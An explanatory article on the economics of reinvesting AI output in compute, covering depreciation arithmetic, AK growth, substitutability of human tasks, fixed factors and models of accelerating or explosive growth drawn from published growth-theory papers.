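# Reinvesting AI Output in Compute During an Economic Takeoff

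## The loop from AI output to more compute

AI systems run on compute, meaning chips and the data centres, power supplies and networks that chips need. When AI systems do work that people once did, whoever receives the value of that work can spend part of it on more compute. The new compute runs more AI systems, which produce more output. Economists and forecasters study this loop because it might raise economic growth far above the few per cent a year typical of rich countries, a change often called an economic takeoff. They disagree about whether the loop can finance itself, how fast it would run, and whether it would speed up.

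A better-known idea about AI and growth is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes later AI systems better. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965. This research increases what each chip can do, whereas reinvestment increases the number of chips. The two can reinforce each other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI research with a channel through which higher economic output pays for more compute, which eases bottlenecks in the research. Many researchers therefore speak of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it.

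### Once round the loop

Suppose a chip costs about $2 an hour to run and can do the work of a human knowledge worker. It might then earn $20 or even $200 an hour, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. These figures are assumptions, and no one has measured them. Part of the surplus after running costs goes to consumption, directly or through dividends. The rest is saving, which in economics means output that nobody consumes, and here it buys more chips. Those chips start work in a data centre months or years later, and the next round begins with more compute.

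That base is a stock, meaning all the compute installed at a given time, and purchases are a yearly flow that adds to it. The stock also loses value every year, because equipment wears out and because working chips are worth less once better ones are on sale. The depreciation rate, δ, is the share of the stock's value lost in a year. If δ is 25%, the owner of $100 billion of compute has to buy $25 billion a year to keep the stock's value constant.

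The accounting identity for the loop is therefore

change in the stock over a year = s × output − δ × stock

where s is the reinvestment rate, the share of output spent on new capital. For a whole economy it is the saving rate. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, write the same identity for machines that can build more machines. If each dollar of compute yields a dollars of output a year, dividing through by the stock gives

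growth rate of the stock = s·a − δ

With depreciation at 25% the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Yearly output per dollar of compute (a) | Share reinvested (s) | New compute as a share of the stock (s·a) | Growth after depreciation | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | 50% | 30% | 5% | 14 years |
| $0.60 | 90% | 54% | 29% | 2.7 years |
| $1.50 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 1.7 years |

Depreciation makes growth very sensitive to s and a. In the top row, 25 of every 30 cents reinvested only replace worn-out or outdated compute. Raising s from 50% to 90% less than doubles purchases but increases growth nearly sixfold. Owners break even when s equals δ divided by a. To keep the stock from shrinking, they must reinvest about 42% of output if each dollar of compute produces $0.60, but only 17% if it produces $1.50.

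The calculation assumes that output is measured after electricity, staff and other running costs, that the price of compute stays constant, and that new chips start working as soon as they are paid for. It also uses the average yield of the whole stock of chips, but a buyer deciding on one more chip needs to know the marginal yield, which can be much lower. 80,000 Hours describes a world without capable robots in which everyone already has the equivalent of a hundred PhDs checking every small decision. In that world, another chip would earn less than it cost, even though the average chip might still look like a good investment.

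### Why saving alone does not do this today

Every economy already reinvests part of its output, but none grows at 50% a year, because labour limits growth. Firms cannot produce more workers the way they produce more machines, and a factory that doubles in size with the same staff does not double its output.

In a standard textbook formula, output rises with a constant power of capital when the number of workers is fixed. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an exponent of 0.3 in an illustrative model. With that exponent, doubling the capital raises output by only 23%, and the yield on each dollar of capital drops from $0.60 to $0.37. If this economy starts in the top row of the table, with half its output reinvested, its capital stock grows at 5% a year at first and its output at only about 1.5%. Both then slow down, and growth stops for good when the stock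 is about 30% larger than at the start, because the yield has fallen to $0.50 and saving only just covers depreciation. If 90% of output is reinvested, growth still stops, but at about three times the original stock.

Real economies keep growing because technology makes each worker more productive. Trammell and Korinek put this productivity growth at roughly 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. They describe labour and capital today as complements, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them, a measure of how easily one input replaces the other, is no greater than one. When it is below one, each input limits how much the other can produce.

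If compute could do the workers' part, AI would remove this obstacle, because reinvestment would enlarge the workforce along with its tools. Erdil and Besiroglu call such labour accumulable, meaning that reinvested output can increase it. The yield a then need not fall as the stock grows, and growth can continue at s·a − δ, which economists call AK growth. This depends on how fully AI replaces workers. If AI only helps people work faster, the number of people remains the limit, and software alone cannot do physical work such as laying bricks. *GATE* (2025), a simulation model from the research organisation Epoch AI, assumes that AI without a body can substitute for human labour at every task. Its developers list this as a limitation because many tasks would in practice also need robots or other equipment.

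### Exponential, explosive and accelerating growth

Growth is exponential when its rate stays constant, so that each doubling takes as long as the one before. If s, a and δ do not change, the loop produces exponential growth, whether the rate is 5% or 50% a year. Exponential growth can be slow, as in rich economies, which have grown roughly exponentially for more than a century.

Erdil and Besiroglu use "explosive growth" to mean growth about ten times as fast as is typical today. Specifically, world output in a year must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, a comparison that excludes rebounds from disasters. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) also set the threshold at 30% annual growth in world output. Because the threshold applies to the world economy, a compute stock that grows by 50%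 a year does not meet it by itself. While AI is a small part of output, its owners can double their capacity repeatedly with little visible effect on the total.

In accelerating growth, also called super-exponential, the growth rate itself rises over time. A feedback loop produces this only if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, as an example from *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) shows. If 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and the owners reinvest a tenth of that output, inputs grow by 2 units, or 1%. Once there are 400 units of input, growing by 1% takes 4 new units, which requires an output of 40. If output is 50, growth rises to 1.25%; if it is only 30, growth falls to 0.75%. Cunningham and colleagues apply an equivalent test to progress in AI algorithms, asking by what percentage the pace of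 improvement rises when the level of the technology rises by 1%. If the answer is below 1%, progress tapers off; at exactly 1% it is exponential, and above 1% it accelerates.

The identity limits the possible sources of lasting acceleration. A rising reinvestment rate speeds up growth for a while, but the rate cannot exceed 100%. With *a* at $0.60 and depreciation at 25%, growth cannot pass 35% a year even if owners reinvest everything. Longer-lived equipment would raise that limit, but only up to a point, because depreciation cannot fall below zero. After that, growth can keep accelerating only if *a* rises, either because each unit of compute does more valuable work or because a dollar buys more units. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this acceleration with robots that double in number in the first year and triple in the second.

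Some models of accelerating growth end in a finite-time singularity, in which output becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can accelerate without reaching a singularity. A singularity does occur if the growth rate rises in proportion to any positive power of the current level of output. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of that level, output eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual claim is that such a curve may fit well for a time, until some limit missing from the equation takes effect.

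Some economists use "explosive" to mean that growth is accelerating. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, define it as super-exponential growth. A world economy growing at a steady 50% a year would be explosive by the 30% threshold but not by their definition. An economy whose growth rose from 2% to 2.5% and then to 3% would be accelerating but still far below 30%.

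### A company, the AI sector, a whole economy

The same identity applies to a single firm, to the AI industry and to an economy, but "output" means something different each time.

For a company, output is revenue. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes its business as such a loop. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), wrote, "Adoption drives revenue, and revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation." As evidence, she points out that the company's compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. This growth is consistent with the loop, but it does not show that revenue paid for the compute, because investors can pay for it too. OpenAI lost $21 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and its rival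 Anthropic has raised $141 billion since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. For a company, then, the identity needs another term for outside money, and the loop finances itself only if reinvested revenue is enough without that term.

AI developers rent much of their compute (Friar describes OpenAI as "partnering rather than owning"), so the owner of the hardware bears the depreciation first and has to recover it through the rent. Developers also receive only part of the value that AI creates as revenue, and this part is called their capture share. If a $20 subscription saves a user $200 of work, the developer can reinvest at most $20, less its costs. A low capture share can leave a company with too little money to expand its compute, even when the technology is very productive.

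Adding up revenues across the AI sector, which includes chip makers, cloud providers and model developers, would count the same dollar several times. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), a study of how AI enters the national accounts, shows why. Data centres are what cloud providers sell, probably the largest cost for model developers, and the main source of demand for makers of chips and servers. A customer's payment to a developer can therefore be counted again as cloud revenue and a third time as chip sales. Value added, which is what each firm sells minus what it buys from other firms, is the better measure. Money also circulates within the sector as investment. For example, Amazon has invested in Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud.

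For a whole economy, output is gross domestic product, and everyone's saving counts, including that of users who gain from AI without paying much for it. The world as a whole cannot draw on outside money, though a single country can still borrow abroad. GATE models the loop at this scale. Investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the output is invested again. Saving also pays for houses and roads, so Erdil and Besiroglu separate the saving rate from the fraction of investment that goes to AI.

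The loop can work for a single developer without working for the AI sector or the national economy. A developer can grow by taking customers from a rival, which leaves the sector no larger. The sector can also grow for years on money from the rest of the economy before national output rises much.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Growth theory establishes which conditions lead to which kind of growth. Its conclusions depend on the assumption that machines can replace workers, and it does not determine today's values of s and a. Simulations add numbers to the theory and calculate a path year by year. Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts and considers the model more useful for broad patterns than for precise figures. Engineering and cost estimates address how soon a chip or a robot could earn back its price, but they usually have to assume an AI system that can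 do a person's whole job.

Company records are the only direct measurements of what compute earns and where the money goes. But they cover a period in which people still do most of the work around the AI, and they mostly give averages, which can hide a falling return on the newest chips. Market prices reflect both what investors expect and their attitude to risk. National statistics can confirm or refute a change in growth, but only after it is large enough to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations.

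## Theory of growth when capital can do human work

Robert Solow's growth model of 1956 is the usual starting point for asking what saving can achieve by itself. In its simplest form, an economy produces output Y from capital K and labour L according to

Y = K^α L^(1−α)

The exponent α lies between zero and one, and a 1% rise in capital raises output by about α%. Because the two exponents add up to one, doubling both inputs doubles output. The yield on each unit of capital, which falls as capital accumulates, is (L/K)^(1−α). Put in place of *a* in the identity for the growth of the stock, it gives a growth rate of

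s·(L/K)^(1−α) − δ

With a fixed workforce, this rate falls to zero when capital per worker reaches (s/δ)^(1/(1−α)).

### Letting compute supply labour

Suppose now that the economy also owns C units of compute, and that each unit can do the work of γ people at any task. Effective labour becomes L + γC, and output is

Y = K^α (L + γC)^(1−α)

The plus sign makes people and compute perfect substitutes. Three steps lead from here to growth that never runs into diminishing returns.

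Once enough compute has accumulated that γC is much larger than L, the human term hardly matters, and output is approximately K^α (γC)^(1−α). Saving can then increase both inputs, K and C.

Suppose the owners divide their wealth W between ordinary capital K and compute C, which costs p per unit, so that W = K + pC. The last dollar spent on ordinary capital adds αY/K to yearly output, and the last dollar spent on compute adds (1−α)Y/(pC). Output is highest when these two amounts are equal, because otherwise moving a dollar to the use that adds more would raise it. The owners therefore put a share α of their wealth into ordinary capital and 1−α into compute.

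Finally, substitute K = αW and C = (1−α)W/p into the formula for output. The two powers of W add up to one, which leaves

Y = A·W, where A = α^α (1−α)^(1−α) (γ/p)^(1−α)

This is the AK growth of the previous section, with wealth in place of capital. The yield A depends on α and on γ/p, the number of workers that a dollar of compute replaces, but not on wealth, W. Wealth therefore grows at s·A − δ as long as s, δ and γ/p stay the same. If compute becomes cheaper or more capable, A rises and growth accelerates, as the next section discusses.

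For a numerical case, take α = 0.3 and count money in units of $100,000. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, or $424,000 of capital per worker. Solow's formula then gives 4.24^0.3 = 1.54 units of output per worker, or $154,000 a year, which is about right for the United States in the early 2020s. Suppose that one unit of compute does one person's work and costs $50,000, so that γ/p = 2. Then

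A = 0.3^0.3 × 0.7^0.7 × 2^0.7 = 0.88

An owner with $1 million buys $300,000 of ordinary capital and 14 AI workers for $700,000, and produces about $882,000 a year. An owner with $10 million produces ten times as much. If owners reinvest half of output and capital depreciates by 25% a year, wealth grows by 19% a year and doubles in four years. Halving the price of compute raises annual output per dollar of wealth (A) from about 0.88 to 1.43, and growth to 47% a year.

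Trammell and Korinek derive the same result with human labour included. Output is then A·(W + pL/γ), so each person adds as much output as the compute that could replace them. In the example, that compute costs $50,000 and a person earns 88% of that, or $44,000 a year, compared with about $108,000 before AI. This fall in wages depends on machines being perfect substitutes for people. If they are close but imperfect substitutes, Trammell and Korinek find that abundant machines raise wages.

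An AI worker can be worth buying at a price far too high to allow rapid growth. In the economy above, ordinary capital earns 11% a year before any AI is introduced. If ordinary capital loses 5% of its value a year and compute loses 25%, investors would pay up to about $350,000 for a machine that does $108,000 of work a year, ignoring electricity. At that price, A is only 0.23. An economy that relied on such machines would have to reinvest most of its output to replace them. Firms may therefore adopt AI profitably and widely before the loop can drive growth without human labour.

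Machines can also become worth buying without a fall in AI prices. Wages rise as general technology improves, so a robot of constant cost and ability eventually becomes cheaper than a person. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will eventually be profitable if someone can build machines for all work at a finite cost.

How close γC is to far exceeding L depends on software that does not yet exist. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI programs used computation as efficiently as the human brain, the Nvidia chips installed in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, equal to 6% of the US labour force. The stock of these chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. If that pace continued, the number of AI researchers they could run would equal the US labour force after another three and a half years.

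### Earlier models of self-reproducing capital

In 1937, before Solow's model, John von Neumann published a model of an economy that reproduces all its own inputs. It appeared in English in 1945 as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*. In this economy, goods are used to produce more goods, and workers enter only through the necessities they consume. Labour never runs short, because the economy can always produce more necessities. Human workers do not multiply on demand in this way, but AI workers could. Von Neumann assumed that owners reinvest everything beyond these necessities, and he showed that the fastest rate at which all goods can expand together equals the interest rate.

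Two papers greatly weakened the conditions for such growth. *A Convex Model of Equilibrium Growth* (Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli, 1990) showed that diminishing returns do not stop growth if the return on extra capital never falls below a sufficiently high floor. With compute that can replace people, *A* is such a floor. *Long-Run Policy Analysis and Long-Run Growth* (Sergio Rebelo, 1991) showed that growth can continue even if some industries depend on scarce inputs, as long as a core of capital goods can reproduce itself without them.

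Trammell and Korinek apply the same reasoning to AI. If machines build machines without human help, but consumer goods still need people, the stock of machines can grow at a constant rate for ever. Under the formula used above, consumption then grows α times as fast. With α at 0.3 and the machine stock growing by 20% a year, consumption would rise by 6% a year. This intermediate case requires the elasticity of substitution in consumer industries to be exactly one. If it is lower, scarce labour limits consumption however many machines there are.

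Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* estimates how much machine intelligence could speed up growth. It adds intelligent machines to a Solow-type model with deliberately cautious assumptions, including that doubling every input less than doubles output. In the main case, general technology improves by 1% a year and computer prices halve every two years. The economy grows at 4.3% a year without machine intelligence and at 45% with it, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

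Most of that jump comes from cheaper computers. If computer prices stayed constant, Hanson's formula would give growth of only about 4.3% a year with machine intelligence, versus 2.9% without it. Capital accumulation adds little by itself because Hanson assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together, but in the AK model growth can be fast even at constant prices. Hanson also left out depreciation and construction time, so his estimate is less cautious than it looks.

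### The cost of an AI worker

Erdil and Besiroglu work backwards, asking how cheap an AI worker must be for the whole economy to grow by 30% a year. They assume no technological progress and no fall in hardware prices. As in the derivation above, savers divide their investment between ordinary capital and AI workers, each of which costs c̄. With a labour exponent of 0.7 and the US figures for capital and workers, growth exceeds 30% if

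c̄ ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

In the AK model, growth before depreciation is s·A, where s is the saving rate and A is output per unit of capital. A is proportional to the cost of an AI worker raised to the power −0.7. The highest cost that still allows a given growth rate is therefore proportional to the saving rate raised to the power 1/0.7, or 10/7.

They calculate the cost from an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and from the price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. This gives a cost of $15,000 per worker and a required saving rate of 20%, which many Western countries have reached. The result is very sensitive to the inputs.

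| Assumption | Cost per AI worker | Saving rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Brain at 10^15 operations a second, negligible depreciation | $15,000 | 20% |
| The same, with 30% depreciation a year | $15,000 | 40% |
| Chip plus three years of electricity, negligible depreciation | $37,500 | 38% |
| First row plus a $100,000 robot for each worker | $115,000 | 83% |
| Brain at 10^16 operations a second | $150,000 | 100% |

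The third row corrects a mismatch in the calculation. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that an H100 costs $30,000 and uses another $30,000 of electricity over three years. On these assumptions, $15,000 is roughly the cost of one year of an AI worker's time, but the inequality should use the cost of adding a worker to the stock. At 40% of its top speed, the chip does the computing of 1.6 brains, so one AI worker requires about $19,000 worth of chip, or $37,500 including electricity over the chip's life. The robot in the fourth row is an illustration based on the price they quote for industrial welding robots, which they leave out of the main calculation.

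Falling hardware prices would make the condition in every row easier to meet, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving time of about two and a half years. Heavy demand for chips could instead raise prices. Erdil and Besiroglu also concede that a larger AI workforce differs from a larger population. Additional people consume goods themselves, but with additional AI workers, consumption per person has to rise, which may be harder without new and better products. They answer that raising everyone to the living standards of the richest residents of their own country would multiply output many times without new technology.

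### When some tasks still need people

All these calculations assume that compute can replace a person at everything. Aghion, Jones and Jones explain that an exception could matter a great deal because growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". If AI can do only some tasks and people must do the rest, the effect on growth depends on σ, which here measures how easily more output from one task can make up for less from another.

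If σ is above one, the human tasks are useful but dispensable. Output eventually becomes proportional to capital again, but with a lower yield. When AI can do a share b of equally important tasks, the yield is b^(1/(σ−1)) times its value under full automation. If AI can do half of all tasks and σ = 2, the yield halves, from 0.88 to 0.44 in the numerical example. Reinvesting half of output would then no longer cover 25% depreciation. Human tasks can therefore stop the reinvestment loop even when they are dispensable, if the yield under full automation is modest.

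At σ = 1, human tasks keep a constant share of spending. Returns to capital diminish again, but only mildly if that share is small. In Hanson's model, a human share of 5% lengthens the doubling time from 18 to 27 months.

If σ is below one, every task is essential, so total output approaches a ceiling even if capital multiplies the output of the automated tasks without limit. If a fraction f of tasks remains human and all inputs can move freely to them, the ceiling is (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)) times the original output. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the ceiling is 100 times the original output if σ is 0.5 and a tenth of tasks remain human. If σ is one third and a quarter of tasks remain human, it is eight times the original output, which is still equivalent to eight years of growth at 30%. On this account, an economy could grow explosively before it reaches the ceiling, provided it has enough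 hardware to greatly expand the output of the automated tasks and the transition is short enough for the gains to produce explosive growth rates.

Charles Jones calls the remaining human tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. Computers can invert matrices at great speed, writes Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft, calculate what would happen if AI did certain tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. For tasks with a share x of current spending, output rises by a factor of

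(1/(1−x))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so automating it completely would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti put the share for all cognitive labour at one third. Automating all of it would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, by half if σ is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its present level if σ is 0.75.

These gains are far smaller than a hundredfold increase, but almost the same algebra produces both. Jones and Tonetti leave two thirds of the economy untouched, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu leave a tenth. Jones and Tonetti also assume that displaced workers don't move into the remaining jobs. If those workers could double the labour available for the other human tasks, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48%.

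Economists disagree about the value of σ. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates between 0.45 and 0.87, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Both start from studies of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti point out that firms can respond to high wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. The measured figures are therefore an upper limit for σ between tasks, which favours the lower value. Jones and Tonetti also note that the share of US business income going to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If σ were above one, that share should have risen as computing became cheaper.

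William Nordhaus looked for similar signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). If capital were becoming a good enough substitute for labour to drive growth, the growth rate, capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock should all be rising. According to Trammell and Korinek, he found that capital and labour were still complements, that the growth rate was not rising, and that information technology's share of the capital stock was not rising quickly. Capital's share of income had risen modestly, for reasons that probably had little to do with computers. Trammell and Korinek add that unpublished work extending the data to 2025 leaves these conclusions unchanged.

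Such tests show that the economy has not yet entered the AK regime. They are weaker evidence about AI that can do most jobs, because the machines in the data could take over only a limited range of tasks. Better AI would reduce the number of tasks people still have to do, but it need not change σ between tasks, which depends on how tasks combine in production and what people want to buy.

### How fast the remaining human tasks disappear

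When human tasks limit output, automating another task raises that limit, even if σ is well below one, because workers can concentrate on the tasks that remain. Trammell and Korinek show that if capital is plentiful and AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output grows exponentially. Their formula implies that explosive growth of 30% a year would require AI to take over about 17% of the remaining human tasks each year if σ is 0.3, or about 12% if σ is 0.5.

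Both figures are far above the historical pace. In the model that Jones and Tonetti fit to US business since 1950, automation starts at 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, or 4% in a version based on the computer industry. Their measurements are rough, because they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far automation had gone in each year. They also find that if automation had stopped in 1950 and machines had improved only at the tasks they already did, the US business sector would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. That result largely disappears if automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated.

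In their simulations, which include feedback from research, growth depends heavily on how fast machines improve. If AI continues the pattern of the whole business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this second case, output becomes infinite before 2060 unless a few tasks must always be done by people. If so, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people themselves become more productive, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year.

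Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that even the fast scenario is too slow. It forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier. This forecast about AI is compatible with the weak-links formula.

Erdil and Besiroglu offer a more general reply. When σ is below one, the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable, because automating each one removes a constraint on everything already automated. If AI automated the same number of tasks every year, growth would be slow at first and extremely fast at the end. A long enough transition could still keep growth below the threshold. For example, a ten-thousandfold increase in output spread evenly over 80 years is only about 12% a year. They consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition, but that estimate is based on studies of how much more computation full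 automation would need than the first economically important AI. Physical work may be the exception, and they regard slow progress in robotics as one of the better reasons for doubt.

People may also keep inventing new tasks for themselves, as they have throughout the industrial era. Trammell and Korinek accept that this could delay full automation well beyond what one would expect from a list of today's jobs. They argue that the delay cannot last forever, because human abilities are finite. Once machines have all of those abilities, they can also do any new work people invent.

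Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that compute can do all economically valuable work. In the slides for the paper, he models the amount of each kind of work as human labour plus the labour equivalent of compute, which is the compute used divided by the amount needed to replace one unit of labour. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As compute becomes abundant, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that future growth could happen without many of today's jobs, which firms may therefore never automate.

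In his model, long-run output is a linear function of compute and labour, as in the AK derivation when human labour is included. Output grows because compute expands. Wages approach the value of the compute needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

A job that stays human is therefore not necessarily a weak link. People might continue to work as priests, athletes or waiters in an economy that grows as fast as its compute, provided that more compute can always make up for the limited supply of their services. Jones's conclusion requires human tasks that are both essential and impossible to automate. Restrepo assumes that no task is impossible to automate, so his result describes where an economy with fully capable AI would end up, but not when it would get there.

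### Land, energy and other fixed factors

Even with complete automation, saving cannot produce some inputs, such as land. These inputs enter the framework in the same way as human tasks, and σ again determines how much they matter. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5% and focus on the case where this share stays constant, which corresponds to σ = 1.

With a constant land share of 5%, the yield on wealth falls slowly as the economy grows. If wealth in the numerical example grows a hundredfold, A drops from 0.88 to 0.70, and growth slows from 19% to 10% a year. Without better technology, growth stops only when wealth reaches about 85,000 times its original size. With technological progress, the long-run growth rate equals the rate of progress divided by the land share. Progress of 1% a year would produce growth of 20% in an economy where capital's share is 95%,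 compared with about 1.5% where capital's share is a third, as it is today.

If σ is below one, nearly all income eventually goes to land or energy, and output reaches a hard ceiling. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that output could grow roughly a hundredfold before then if resource use rises in proportion to output. They base this on the fact that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and that sunlight supplies about a thousand times as much energy as people use. At 30% a year, hundredfold growth would take less than 18 years, so physical limits of this kind would not prevent explosive growth, but they would end it.

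These totals do not measure how quickly an economy can bring new land and energy into use. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that σ between energy and other inputs is much lower over a few years than over several decades, because it takes time to replace equipment and develop alternatives. An economy that doubles its compute every year or two would have less time to do either, so energy could slow its growth long before it approached any physical limit.

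## Theory of reinvestment that accelerates growth

Spending on compute can grow much faster than the economy, but only for a few years, because it can't exceed total output. If an economy raises the share of output it spends on compute from 1% to 30%, investment in compute grows thirtyfold. If investment triples every year, about the pace at which OpenAI's compute grew from 2023 to 2025, the increase takes 3.1 years. Raising the share from 30% to 100% would take little more than another year, but it would leave nothing to consume, and investment could then grow only as fast as output.

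The compute stock keeps expanding after the share stops rising, because purchases still exceed what wears out. If output grows by 3% a year and depreciation is 25%, the stock approaches about 3.6 years' worth of purchases and its growth slows to the same 3%. Cunningham and colleagues count this limit among the best arguments against a lasting acceleration of AI progress. They cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and productivity may not rise fast enough to keep funding that growth.

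Growth can therefore keep accelerating only if the yield *a* keeps rising, so that each round of investment is more productive than the last.

### Cheaper compute

The yield rises if compute becomes cheaper for reasons outside the reinvestment loop and each unit of compute still produces the same value. In the example where a dollar of compute yields $0.60 a year and owners reinvest half, the number of chips grows by 5% a year if 25% of them wear out annually. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving time of two and a half years for the price of compute. At that rate, a reinvested dollar buys twice as many chips after two and a half years, and growth rises to 35% a year. Growth reaches 95% a year after five years and 215% after seven and a half.

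The part of growth that comes from new purchases therefore rises exponentially, so growth accelerates but does not reach a singularity. The effect is weaker if production also needs buildings and other ordinary capital. In the AK example of the previous section, halving the price of compute multiplied the yield by 1.6.

Falling computer prices do not accelerate growth if diminishing returns offset them. In Hanson's model, computer prices halve every two years and growth still settles at a constant 45%. For growth to accelerate, the amount customers pay for each chip's work must also fall more slowly than the price of the chip. If both halve, a dollar of compute earns the same as before.

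### When output raises its own yield

A stronger form of acceleration occurs when the yield depends on output itself, for example because a richer economy does more research. The standard equation for this case is

dY/dt = k·Y^(1+ω)

where ω measures how strongly output feeds back on growth. The growth rate is g = k·Y^ω, so when output rises by 1%, the growth rate rises by about ω%. Because output rises at rate g, the growth rate itself rises at rate ω·g, which means dg/dt = ω·g². The reciprocal 1/g therefore falls by ω every year. It starts at 1/g0, where g0 is the initial growth rate, and reaches zero after

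1/(ω·g0) years

At that date growth and output are infinite. With initial growth of 10% and ω = 0.5, this happens after 20 years.

| Years from the start | Growth rate | Output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 20% | 4 |
| 15 | 40% | 16 |
| 17.5 | 80% | 64 |
| 19 | 200% | 400 |

The growth rate doubles each time the remaining period halves. For most of the 20 years, the curve is hard to distinguish from an ordinary boom. The date is very sensitive to both inputs. Starting from growth of 3% instead of 10% delays it to year 67, and reducing ω to 0.05 delays it to year 200.

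Depreciation also changes the date. Suppose that purchases add 30% to the stock each year, 25% wears out, and the yield rises with output at ω = 0.5. The simple formula with growth of 5% gives 40 years, but solving the equation with depreciation included gives 14, because growth after depreciation is very sensitive to the yield. If purchases start below depreciation, the stock shrinks, the yield falls with it, and growth never takes off.

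In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to AI software that improves itself. They take a feedback exponent of 0.39 from published central estimates and assume a doubling time of 4.5 months for software capability, which gives a singularity after 16.65 months. The result is 19 months if the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months, and 11.5 months under a third interpretation of the doubling time. They present these figures as illustrations and warn against treating them as forecasts.

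Li and colleagues also prove that uncertainty about the exponent can make the average waiting time infinite, even if everyone is sure that the exponent is positive. The formula gives a wait of 10,000 years for an exponent of 0.001 at 10% growth, and exponents close to zero produce waits so long that they dominate any average. A forecaster who cannot rule out such values cannot give a meaningful expected date, but can still give a probability for a particular decade.

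Such curves have a poor record as predictions. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted one to data covering two thousand years of world population, and their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, which is now about a month away.

### Research paid for by output

Research is the best-studied reason for the yield to rise. Growth theorists usually describe technical progress by

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·R^λ

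where A is the level of technology and R is research effort. A 1% increase in effort raises yearly progress by λ%. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If research effort grows steadily by 1% a year, technology ends up growing by λ/β% a year, and this ratio is the return to research.

Suppose that output is proportional to A and that a fixed share of it pays for research. If the capital stock does not change, growth accelerates only when the return to research exceeds one. Now let owners reinvest in capital too, so that output is A·K^α. An extra 1% of output eventually buys 1% more capital, which adds α% to output. It also buys 1% more research, which eventually adds λ/β%. Growth accelerates if the two together give back more than the original 1%, that is, if

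α + λ/β > 1

The two loops can accelerate growth together even when neither could alone. With α = 0.7, λ = 0.4 and β = 1, capital contributes 0.7 and research 0.4, for a total of 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. With α = 0.3, roughly the value in today's economy, and the same λ and β, the total is 0.7, which is below it. Automation increases α because it lets capital do more of the work. At α = 1, the AK case of the previous section, any return to research above zero makes growth accelerate.

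The same example can be written as a table of elasticities.

| | Effect of 1% more technology | Effect of 1% more capital |
|---|---|---|
| On yearly additions to technology | +0.4% | +0.28% |
| On yearly additions to capital | +1% | +0.7% |

If an economy has 0.4% more technology and 1% more capital, the table implies that its yearly additions to technology rise by 0.44% and its additions to capital by 1.1%. These percentage increases are 1.1 times those in the stocks, so both growth rates rise. This 1.1 is the table's dominant eigenvalue, the factor by which the table multiplies a mix of increases whose proportions it leaves unchanged. With α = 0.3, the eigenvalue would be 0.7 and growth would slow down.

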